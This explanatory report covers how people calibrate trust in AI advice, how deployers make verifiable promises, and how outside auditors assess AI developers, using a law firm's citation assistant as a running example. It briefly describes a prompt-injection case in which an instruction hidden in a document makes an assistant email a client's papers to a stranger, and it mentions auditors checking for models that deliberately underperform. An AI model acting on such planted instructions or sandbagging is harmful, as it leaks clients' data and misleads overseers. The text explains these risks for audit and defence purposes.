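Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when an AI's displayed confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. For each puzzle, people answered, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right for ten of the puzzles. The researchers counted a label as calibrated if right advice carried high confidence or wrong advice carried low confidence, and as miscalibrated if the reverse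 was true. After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated labels, compared with 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated labels.

Misleading confidence labels caused errors in both directions. For people who started with a wrong answer and then received correct advice, the researchers used an index where a value above 1 means that people rejected the advice more often than they took it. The index was 0.54 when the advice was labeled high confidence and 6.29 when it was labeled low confidence. A similar index for people who started with the right answer and received wrong advice rose from 0.14 with a low label to 0.46 with a high one. In this experiment, understating the AI's confidence increased rejection of good advice at least as much as overstating it increased acceptance of bad advice.

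The "calibrated" labels in the experiment by Fregosi and colleagues always showed whether the advice was right. Real confidence scores can't do that, because even well-calibrated ones give some wrong answers the same score as right ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that good confidence scores make people good at telling right advice from wrong. Each participant saw eight labels that pointed the right way, seven that pointed the wrong way and five marked medium. Taken together, the labels were barely worth following, but people followed them anyway. The experiment does show that people's ability to tell right advice from wrong came largely from the labels, and was only as good as the labels were. It had no group that saw the advice without labels, so it doesn't show whether labels are better than nothing.

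Steyvers and colleagues had models express confidence in words by beginning explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They varied these phrases independently of the model's real confidence, then selected the cases in which the two matched. In those cases, people were better at judging which answers were right, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

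This seems to be because the participants had no better answers of their own. Most knew little about the subjects, and they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the model's answers to the same questions were right in 39 per cent. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if one can act on it, and the participants could not look anything up. A lawyer who sees low confidence beside a citation can look up the case, so the same warning could be much more useful in a law firm than it was in this experiment.

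Long answers are also difficult because a single score has to cover many claims. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing uncertainty to people answering hard medical questions. Each of the 192 participants received eight questions with a model's answers, four of which were right. One group saw a score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, a third saw uncertain words shaded in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

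Shading individual words made people agree with the model more. The other two displays did not, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the three reliably improved accuracy. Scoring each step also made people less likely to search the web or open the links provided, as if the scores made checking unnecessary. The scores are a poor substitute for a search, which can reveal errors that the scores miss because the model is confident.

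The increase in agreement is surprising because the shading was intended as a warning. One possible explanation is that shading a few words makes the rest look safe. People may also misunderstand the shading, which reflects how probable each word was when the model produced it. As Bo and colleagues point out, this measures uncertainty about the wording, not the meaning. A model can give "film" and "movie" similar probabilities while being confident about the fact, or give a false date a high probability.

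### Disclaimers and hints

Bo and colleagues directly compared three remedies, using advice that was right about half the time. Their 400 participants answered two difficult reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw the plain advice. Others saw it with a reminder to verify the information, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer left out so they had to work out what the model was recommending.

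The model's advice raised accuracy on the reasoning questions from 36 to 46 per cent. People would have reached 62 per cent if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, so they lost most of the possible gain by trusting the wrong one.

On the reasoning questions, only the reminder significantly improved discrimination. People who saw it accepted more right advice and less wrong advice. Highlighting and omitted answers both made people reject more wrong advice, but they also seem to have made people reject more right advice, although that increase was not statistically significant. On the jars, none of the three remedies improved discrimination. People also took considerably longer when the answer was omitted.

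Bo and colleagues measure discrimination in this experiment by dividing the share of right advice that people follow by the share of wrong advice that they follow. If a remedy lowered the first from 60 to 40 per cent and the second from 40 to 20, the ratio would rise from 1.5 to 2. But if right and wrong advice were equally common, people would give up as much of one as of the other and get no more answers right. A higher ratio by itself is therefore weak evidence that a remedy is useful. The evidence for the reminder is stronger, because people followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice.

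Still, disclaimers seem unlikely to help much. The general reminder did not indicate which answers were wrong, so any benefit must have come from making people think harder. The result comes from two questions, and the same reminder did not work on the jars. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last, since people learn to ignore a warning that is always there. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, one group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, but McVerry reports that it did not reduce their trust.

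### Explanations, sources and checks

An explanation should let people judge an answer on its merits, but it can also mislead them. Fregosi and colleagues cite experiments in which persuasive explanations made wrong advice look right, and others in which incoherent explanations made people reject correct advice. Explanations added no benefit in Bansal's experiment with law school questions, and long ones only raised confidence in Steyvers and colleagues' work. Explanations might work better if they gave people something to check for themselves, as a source does.

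People may be reassured by sources they never open. Ryser and colleagues cite research in which people trusted answers with references more, even when the references were invented or irrelevant. Their trust usually fell once they checked the references and found them inaccurate. Sources can thus help readers who check them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For other readers, sources work much like a polished interface, raising trust whether or not the answer is correct. This is particularly awkward for the law firm because the assistant's false citations look exactly like the sources that should help expose them.

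Designers can try to get people to check the information they are given. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, one group had to click a verification button before continuing, and another could click it if they wished. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked it, according to McVerry. People who used the button found the false information less credible, but those who had the option and ignored it did not.

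This is encouraging, but every participant received false information, so the experiment does not show whether the button helps people spot errors or makes them doubt everything. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with true information too and see whether people who checked it trusted it more afterward. The people who chose to click may also have been more doubtful already.

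Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes it harder for people to accept advice without thinking. Designers can leave out the final answer, as Bo and colleagues did, or make people answer before they see the advice. In the experiment on predicting arrests, answering first brought people's overall reliance closer to the right level but did not make them better at telling when to rely on the AI. This evidence suggests that forced effort mostly changes how much people rely on AI. It would probably help more if it also directed their effort to the answers most likely to be wrong.

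### Incentives and feedback

The largest improvement in discrimination came from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which used the same kind of puzzles with 450 people. About half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. The table covers the questions on which people consulted the chatbot.

| | Followed its right answers | Followed its wrong answers | Difference |
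|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Both | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

People followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, so they had not simply become less trusting of the chatbot overall. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers, even though they had money at stake and kept getting evidence that the chatbot made mistakes.

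Part of the improvement probably came from people solving the puzzles better. On a question without the chatbot, people with incentives and feedback got 64 per cent right, against 42 per cent for the others. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents can see that a chatbot's answer of 10 cents is wrong. But because people with incentives and feedback were more accurate on their own, following a wrong chatbot could also lower their accuracy more. When the chatbot was wrong, they got 45.5 per cent right, about 19 points less than on the question without it. The others dropped by about 12 points.

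Shaw and Nave always gave the money and the feedback together, so their experiment cannot show which one mattered. The film experiments tested money alone, but nearly all the advice in them was wrong, so they cannot show whether money helped people tell good advice from bad. Some of the improvement in accuracy may have come from people using the AI less. In Study 3, for example, people with money at stake asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for people without it. If the advice had been good, they would have got fewer answers right by asking less often.

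Lawyers already have strong reasons to avoid filing a false citation, so the firm would gain more from giving them feedback than from adding a bonus. A lawyer who overlooks a bad citation may not find out for months, if ever. The firm could extend the test with planted errors so that, as soon as lawyers finish a memo, they learn which false citations they missed and which sound ones they removed. Lawyers can't detect an invented case by thinking harder, as they could a wrong answer to a puzzle, so the feedback would have to teach them which citations to look up. The test would also need plenty of sound citations, or the lawyers would learn only to distrust the assistant.

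## Verifiable commitments: what makes a promise count as evidence

The law firm can plant errors in old memos to see whether its lawyers catch them. Its clients can't run this test, so they have to rely largely on what the firm tells them about the assistant, much as the firm has to rely on what the developer says about the underlying model.

A statement that a system is safe or reliable is weak evidence, because a careless company can make it as easily as a careful one. According to Damien Charlotin's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (LLRX), lawyers who have to explain invented citations to a court often say they trusted a vendor's claims. One had used a drafting program called EVE after hearing in training sessions that it had "safeguards in place to minimize hallucinations", meaning false but plausible output. That claim may well have been true, since nearly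 every such product has some safeguard and "minimize" does not commit the vendor to any limit on errors. The article also compares vendors' past and present marketing, and beSpacific's summary of it (2026) reports that most vendors overclaimed and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly.

### How much a promise should change someone's mind

Suppose a client thinks a deployer is as likely to be trustworthy as not. If 90 per cent of trustworthy deployers promise that their systems are safe, and 80 per cent of untrustworthy ones do too, then out of 100 of each kind, 170 make the promise and 90 of those deserve trust. Hearing the promise should raise the client's confidence from 50 per cent to only 53. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

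P(trustworthy | promise) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.53

Now suppose that outsiders can find out whether a deployer has kept its promise, and that the deployer would lose a lot by breaking it. Perhaps 80 of the 100 trustworthy deployers will still make the promise, with the rest worried about breaking it through bad luck, but only 10 of the untrustworthy ones will. The client's confidence in a deployer that makes the promise should then rise to 80 in 90, or 89 per cent. Silence also becomes more informative. A deployer that declines to make this promise has an 18 per cent chance of being trustworthy, compared with 33 per cent for one that declines to make a promise it could break with little loss.

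Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, uses the same rule to show that any sign of trustworthiness, however reassuring it looks, should raise people's confidence only if trustworthy companies are more likely to display it than untrustworthy ones.

Signalling theory explains when this condition holds. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, a degree can show employers that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get. A promise can work the same way if untrustworthy deployers find it harder to keep. Suppose a promise brings in $100,000 of extra business, but a deployer must pay $200,000 if it fails a later check. A trustworthy deployer that fails 5 per cent of the time expects to pay $10,000, so it gains by promising. An untrustworthy one that fails 80 per cent of the time expects to pay $160,000, so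 it does better not to promise. With these figures, any penalty between $125,000 and $2 million makes promising worthwhile only for the trustworthy deployer. A smaller penalty would let untrustworthy deployers profit from the promise, and a larger one would deter trustworthy deployers as well.

### From principles to verifiable claims

By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed its own. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, argued that developers should make verifiable claims instead. They pointed out that airline passengers trust a manufacturer because of the laws, institutions and technology that keep aircraft safe, not because of its publicity about safety.

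"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can offer evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true. This is a looser standard than mathematical proof. The paper's examples of developers' claims range from following specified rules on data use to acting in line with society's interests. An investigator could show that a company had broken its data rules, but it is hard to say what would disprove the claim about society's interests.

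They also proposed ten ways to support such claims, including outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, records of how a system was built and used, and secure hardware. They warned that without these measures, people may resort to "blind trust or blind rejection", the two extremes of blanket trust.

Brundage and colleagues borrowed a distinction from safety engineering between a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. If a firm claims that its citations are reliable and produces a sample of good ones, the sample is the evidence. The firm still needs an argument that next month's citations will resemble the sample.

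Sixteen AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, but nobody planned how to verify them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

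These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. But an outsider cannot distinguish a promise that a company has kept without disclosing it from one it has broken. The companies also committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which was too vague for them or their critics to say exactly when they had done so. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. They also want commitments to fit each company's role, since some signatories mostly don't develop models and have few weights to protect.

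### The six parts of a usable commitment

Suppose the law firm tells its clients, "Our AI assistant provides reliable citations." The firm has to add six things to make this a promise that clients can use as evidence.

| Part | What the vague promise leaves open | The rewritten promise |
|---|---|---|
| Task and context | Which citations, in which documents | It covers case citations in employment-law documents that the firm drafts with the assistant and files in court. |
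| Measurable threshold | How many errors are too many | In a sample of 300 citations, no more than 6 will refer to a case that does not exist or does not support the sentence citing it. |
| Test | How anyone would find out | Every quarter, the checker picks the sample at random from all such filings and looks up each case in court records. |
| Who checks | Whose word clients are taking | A law librarian from outside the firm does the test for a fixed fee and sends the result straight to clients. |
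| Consequence of failure | What the firm loses | The firm refunds a tenth of that quarter's fees for these documents and stops using the assistant for citations until it passes a new test. |
| Expiry | Whether the promise still holds | It ends after a year, or as soon as the developer replaces the model, and the firm must test again before renewing it. |

A pass is stronger evidence when the sample is larger. A firm with 1 per cent of its citations wrong will fail this test about once in thirty quarters, while one with 5 per cent wrong will fail more than 99 per cent of the time. A client who initially thought these two error rates equally likely could be over 99 per cent confident of the lower one after a pass. If the librarian had checked only 20 citations and allowed no errors, a pass would have raised that confidence to just 70 per cent. Even a firm with a 1 per cent error rate has about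 a one in eight chance of failing at least one of the four larger tests in a year, which is a reason to keep the refund modest.

Who checks a promise matters because outsiders have good reason to doubt companies that are "checking their own homework", as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues put it in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They also warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so the promise needs an expiry date.

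Some promises are hard to put in this form. For example, the firm has no way to test the developer's promise to delete clients' papers.

### Rules, appeals and redress

The rewritten promise is about averages. It allows up to six bad citations in 300, and the other 294 don't help a client whose case depends on one of the six. Online platforms have the same problem on a much larger scale. Their trust-and-safety teams, which deal with spam, fraud, harassment and other abuse, make so many decisions that even a low error rate means closing many innocent people's accounts.

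Besides undergoing audits and publishing transparency reports, platforms let users contest decisions. They publish their rules, tell users which rule they broke, hear appeals and reverse mistakes. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes much of this compulsory. Most platforms must give reasons when they remove a user's content and must accept complaints for at least six months afterwards. They can't decide complaints by software alone. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an outside dispute body, though its decision does not bind the platform.

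The firm could similarly publish its rules on when lawyers may use the assistant, tell clients which documents it helped to draft, and ask a partner who isn't on the case to review any complaint. If the complaint is justified, the firm could correct the filing at its own expense. Complaints would also reveal errors that the quarterly sample misses.

A complaints procedure is evidence of trustworthiness only if complaints can succeed. TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals for websites to display, received 3,416 complaints about its members from January 2003 onwards. According to Edelman, it concluded that none of them required a member to change anything, undergo an on-site audit or lose its seal. It is hard to believe that all of those complaints were groundless. Edelman suggests that regulators could make certifiers publish complaints, or could collect and count the complaints themselves,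 as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines.

### Privacy seals that misled people

Privacy seals offer a rare chance to test whether a sign of trustworthiness is reliable. Edelman studied two, TRUSTe's seal and a stricter one from BBBOnLine, by comparing sites with and without them among roughly half a million of the web's most popular sites. He judged which sites deserved trust using ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to sites with single-use email addresses to count the junk mail, and installed their downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

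| Seal | Sites displaying it | Trustworthy, with the seal | Trustworthy, without it | What 50% confidence should become on seeing the seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 94.6% | 97.5% | 31% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 99.0% | 97.5% | 71% |

The last column applies Bayes' rule to Edelman's counts. Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have TRUSTe's seal, so a shopper who saw it should have become more suspicious. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

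The result for BBBOnLine is much less certain, since only three of its sites were untrustworthy. Its advantage was not statistically significant, and the estimate for sites with forms or downloads was unfavorable to the seal. At most, the figures suggest that stricter checks kept the seal from attracting untrustworthy companies.

TRUSTe relied mostly on companies' self-assessments. Companies paid up to $7,999 a year for the seal, so TRUSTe lost money whenever it refused one, and it had revoked only two seals in ten years. BBBOnLine charged similar fees but required members to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints.

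TRUSTe's seal also seems to have got worse over time. None of the 28 sites that displayed it in January 1998 later proved untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 that displayed it in January 2006. Edelman had no ratings from earlier years, so he judged past members by their later behaviour. He suggests that users were slow to learn, so later members profited from the good reputation of the first ones.

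TRUSTe (2006) responded to Edelman's study by saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something before getting the seal. Both statements are compatible with Edelman's result, because if untrustworthy sites are more eager to apply, a certifier can reject 12 per cent of applicants and still have members who are worse than average.

A better objection is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor, on whose advisory board Edelman sat, measured spam and spyware. Edelman grants that a site could send people hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal, but he answers that users take a seal as a general sign of good business practice. If so, TRUSTe and the users understood the seal to promise different things, and it would have misled people less if TRUSTe had specified on the seal which practices it covered.

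Strictness had a price. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 seals, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed the privacy programme to new ones.

### Making failure costly

TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, and BBBOnLine's disclaimed liability. Some AI companies now promise more. On the website for Fin, its AI customer-service agent, Intercom offers to pay $1 million to customers in a special programme if Fin resolves fewer than 65 per cent of queries. The threshold looks demanding, since BTW Media puts the resolution rates in vendors' published success stories at around 50 to 70 per cent. The promise's weak point is how resolutions are measured. BTW Media advises buyers to audit what counts as a resolution, how often customers come back unhappy, and which conversations the figures leave out. The programme is also limited to high-volume customers who apply,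 so Intercom may be able to choose those it expects to do well.

A separate offer, Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025), gives new customers their money back if they are dissatisfied after at least 250 paid conversations in their first 90 days. The customer decides whether the service was satisfactory, so nobody has to define a resolution. But the refund covers only what the customer spent on Fin, up to $1 million, and not any harm caused by a wrong answer.

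Developers can also agree to pay for claims that arise from their model's errors. According to Terms.Law's *AI and Data Licensing*, vendors will do this if the customer has put the recommended safeguards in place, and the two sides then negotiate over which safeguards are adequate. The law firm should check which safeguards such a clause requires. If they include looking up every citation, the developer has promised to pay only for errors that the firm's lawyers would almost always have caught.

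Insurance is more complicated because it reduces what a failure costs the deployer. Careless deployers may want it most, just as bad drivers may want more car insurance than good ones. Being insured is therefore evidence of safety only if the insurer examines the system and either refuses to cover unsafe systems or charges more for them. Fortune (2025) reports that a start-up called AIUC intends to do this. It combines a technical standard, audits that try to make AI agents fail, and policies whose price depends on how safe the system is. A client who knew the price would learn how safe the insurer thinks the system is, and the insurer loses money if it is wrong.

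A deployer that says it is insured should say what the policy covers. Armilla, which sells up to $25 million of cover per organisation (Armilla AI, 2026), is unlikely to pay for a single incident. According to The Stack, it pays when a system performs worse than expected over a period, for instance if its error rate rises from 5 to 15 per cent. This cover is useful evidence because someone must have measured the system at the start, but a client who receives one false citation might get nothing. Cowbell's policy, which will be sold to smaller US businesses from January 2027, is triggered by individual incidents, such as an agent exceeding its authority or giving inaccurate output. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that the policy may pay to correct the output and notify the people who received it.

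Older policies may cover very little. The Stack says a $5 million policy might limit AI claims to $25,000, and Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that insurers have been adding AI exclusions to several types of business policy, leaving gaps between them. Most law firms' professional liability policies don't expressly exclude AI, according to IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*. But it is unclear whether they would cover a firm that filed six fictitious citations without checking them properly, because an insurer could argue that this was not a legal service to the client.

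### Who profits from overtrust

All this assumes that deployers want people's trust to match the evidence, and many have reason not to. A company usually sells more when customers overestimate its product. Edelman notes that websites could show a seal to some visitors at random and measure whether sales rose. He also cites research in which merchants with seals charged more without losing customers. A seal could raise sales even if the site didn't deserve it. If the firm told clients that 30 per cent of the assistant's citations are wrong before its lawyers check them, it might lose business to a rival that simply called its own tool reliable.

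Buyers can change this by refusing vague promises. tianpan.co's *The Warranty Problem* (2026) reports that more of them are asking for accuracy thresholds, the right to inspect how a model behaves, and compensation when it falls short. Some vendors also tie their income to results. Intercom charges for each query Fin resolves, and its representative O'Reilly told the payments company Stripe that "for us to win, our users have to win". This holds only to the extent that users can tell a real resolution from a customer who gave up. A company that buys a hundred thousand answers a month can check a sample, but someone with a single lawsuit has too few answers to sample and lacks the bargaining power to demand specific terms.

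Liability protects smaller customers too, at least when they can prove what went wrong. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, as Insure Your Agent recounts. But liability does not always fall on the company that encouraged the overtrust. The law firm Barclay Damon expects professionals who rely on unverified AI output to fall below their profession's standards, so a lawyer who believed a vendor's marketing may still have to answer for a false citation. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, when an agent causes harm, the deployer may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that the deployer set it up badly. A law firm that uses an AI assistant therefore has a strong reason to check the assistant's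 work, while the developer has a weaker reason to moderate its claims.

Legislators and courts could shift some of that cost. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes if they have not taken reasonable care. Specific promises would also help, because a court can enforce a limit of 6 errors in 300 much more easily than a claim to be reliable. For the same reason, a deployer that profits from overtrust will prefer vaguer wording. If a deployer could make a checkable promise and chooses not to, clients can reasonably hold that against it.

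### When the target distorts the work

A precise promise can also do harm. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), O'Neill complains that the people who hold schools, hospitals and police forces to account choose indicators that are easy to measure, even when they measure quality poorly. Schools then have a reason to pick the exam board with the easiest papers, and hospitals have a reason to concentrate on whatever shortens waiting lists fastest. "Perverse incentives are real incentives," O'Neill says, adding that the public then blames professionals for responding to them.

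The firm's promise could have similar effects. Lawyers could pass the test by citing only famous cases, or very few cases, which would weaken their clients' arguments. The firm might move its most careful people from contracts, which nobody checks, to the employment filings that the librarian checks. A customer-service agent could raise its resolution rate by making it harder to reach a human.

O'Neill's remedy is to have people with enough time and experience judge the work as a whole and report on it. That is hard to combine with a promise that clients can check themselves. In the Gresham College lecture, O'Neill says that accountability has to give institutions a reason to perform well and give non-experts evidence they can use, and that the same evidence may not do both. An expert's judgement of a legal argument is harder to manipulate than a count of bad citations, but a client can't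 easily tell whether the judgement is fair.

The firm could ask the librarian for the count and also pay an experienced outside lawyer to judge whether the citations in ten of the sampled filings were the ones a good lawyer would have chosen. The refund should depend only on the count, since the two sides could argue about the lawyer's opinion for months. But if the count stayed low while the lawyer's opinions became less favorable, the firm and its clients would know to change the measure when the promise came up for renewal.

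## Audits by outsiders

Court records show the librarian whether a citation is genuine, but not whether the developer deletes clients' papers. The developer's own staff could find that out, but they have a stake in the answer. Outsiders who test the public product have no such stake, but they cannot examine models that the developer uses only internally, switch off a model's safeguards to learn what it does without them, or find out whether managers followed their own rules before a release. An audit is meant to give independent people the access that staff have.

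In August 2026, for example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, could read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but nobody could have learned how close the figure was to two by testing Claude.

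### Four levels of assurance

How much an audit can prove depends on what the auditors saw and for how long. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers, meaning companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. The level describes how confident the auditors can be in their conclusions, not how safe the company is, so a high-level audit could still conclude that a company's safeguards are poor.

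| Level | Duration | What the auditors can see | Estimated cost | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, which they can query with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| 2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some inner workings of the main systems, samples of training logs, decision records, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
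| 3 (high) | Several years | The full inner workings of every model, and any process or decision they choose to examine | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself and unannounced visits | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that large investments would begin soon.

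Suppose auditors at each level examined the developer's promise to delete clients' papers. At level 1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, try to get round the safeguards, read documents and interview a few key people. They would see the deletion policy and a written statement that staff follow it. They might notice if the policy contradicted the contract with the law firm, but not if staff ignored the policy, because they take most of what the company tells them on trust. A typical level 1 conclusion is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The system might still have that ability if drawing it out takes more skill or time than the auditors had.

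Level 2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and compare what staff do with what the policies require. They can detect carelessness and cherry-picked results, and could report, for example, that the company followed its release procedure. To check the deletion promise, they could pick 300 papers that the developer should have deleted and search its systems for copies. If the developer had wrongly kept 1 per cent of all such papers, the auditors would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if a manager had moved the copies to a system the auditors did not know about, the chance would be zero, however large the sample. Level 2 auditors have to assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

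At level 3, auditors may examine anything and monitor the company continuously, so they would probably learn of the extra storage. They also account for the company's computing power closely enough to confirm that it has not secretly trained a model above an agreed size. Someone could still deceive them by tampering with the monitoring or colluding with others. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for these audits, and an oversight body to receive the unredacted reports.

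Level 4 is for cases such as an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, where the audit must withstand a determined, well-funded cheat. Several independent teams would inspect sites without warning and take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and employees could earn rewards for revealing hidden computing power. The teams could confirm that a company had kept to agreed limits on retraining models for dangerous purposes, even if it had tried to evade them. They could still miss a new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

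Progress since January 2026 has been mostly in access. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could use only what ordinary users could. They counted METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first level 1 audits, which typically include access to a model's reasoning. Few outside evaluators had that access in 2025. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR staff have also worked inside Anthropic since October with access much like an employee's, which is at least level 2.

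Besides having access, level 2 auditors must confirm that the models they examine are the ones the company has deployed, which hardware can help to prove. Level 3 still looks some way off. In December Anthropic refused to give a parliamentary committee the unredacted version of a METR report, the kind of document a level 3 oversight body would routinely receive.

### Right about the part, wrong about the company

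Auditors can be right about everything they examined and still give people the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

The auditors may examine only the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer usually has many others, including research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for particular customers. If the law firm bought an adapted version with fewer safeguards, it would learn little about that version from a favourable audit of the developer's main chatbot.

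The system may also change after the audit, even if the model stays the same. Developers can alter its instructions, its filters, the sources it searches and the tools it can use. Suppose the assistant gets 95 per cent of citations right when it can search a database of court decisions, and 70 per cent when it cannot. If the developer disconnects the database a week after the audit, the auditors' figure of 95 per cent is out of date.

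Functions that are safe separately can be unsafe when combined. An assistant that can read confidential papers but not send anything cannot leak them, and neither can one that can send emails but has no access to the papers. If the firm connects the two functions, an opponent could hide an instruction in a document and get the assistant to email a client's papers to a stranger. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model itself has worrying abilities.

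Finally, auditors may examine the security of the wrong thing. A developer can protect its public service well but leave its model weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditors tested. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier developers.

They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. How often auditors review each part should depend on how fast it changes. Reviewing a company's safety culture once or twice a year may be enough, but a new release or a serious incident needs its own review, and filters and settings need automatic monitoring.

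### What a deployer still has to have audited

The assurance levels do not cover companies that only deploy other companies' models. Brundage and colleagues focus on developers because one developer's improvements benefit everyone who builds on its model. They add that an audit of a deployer is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

But even an excellent audit of the developer would not answer most of the questions the law firm's clients have. It might not cover false citations. When Brundage and colleagues compared their risk categories with 300 recent AI incidents, the categories left out incidents that had not caused very significant harm, such as a machine learning book with invented citations. An invented citation can matter a great deal to one client even if a frontier audit doesn't look for that kind of harm.

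The firm would need its own auditor to answer at least five questions.

| Question | Why the developer's audit does not answer it | What the firm's auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the version that the developer's auditors examined? | The developer may sell several versions and replace them often | Compare version records with the audit report |
| How accurate is it on the firm's work? | The firm has its own instructions, databases and mix of cases | Check a random sample of its citations |
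| Can its functions do harm in combination? | The firm decides what the assistant may read and send | Try to make it leak a dummy document |
| Do the lawyers check its output? | The developer's auditors never meet them | Plant errors and count how many they catch |
| Who can see clients' papers? | The firm keeps its own copies and may use other suppliers | Inspect access records and a sample of deletions |

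The question about the lawyers may matter most. Suppose 30 per cent of the assistant's citations are wrong, and the lawyers look up nine in ten and correct every error they find. Then 3 per cent of the citations that reach a court are wrong. A worse model with a 50 per cent error rate would raise that figure to 5 per cent. If the model stayed the same but busy lawyers looked up only six in ten, the figure would rise to 12 per cent, and no audit of the developer could reveal that increase.

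None of these checks requires access to the inside of the model, so they should cost far less than even a level 1 audit.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals, lost money whenever it refused one. An auditor has much the same problem when the company being audited chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator.

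The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept hiring their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors hired by the plants they inspected reported that 7 per cent of the plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. A pass was therefore almost worthless as evidence that a plant complied. Even if every plant that failed had exceeded the limit, learning that a plant had passed should have raised someone's confidence that it complied only from 41 per cent to 44.

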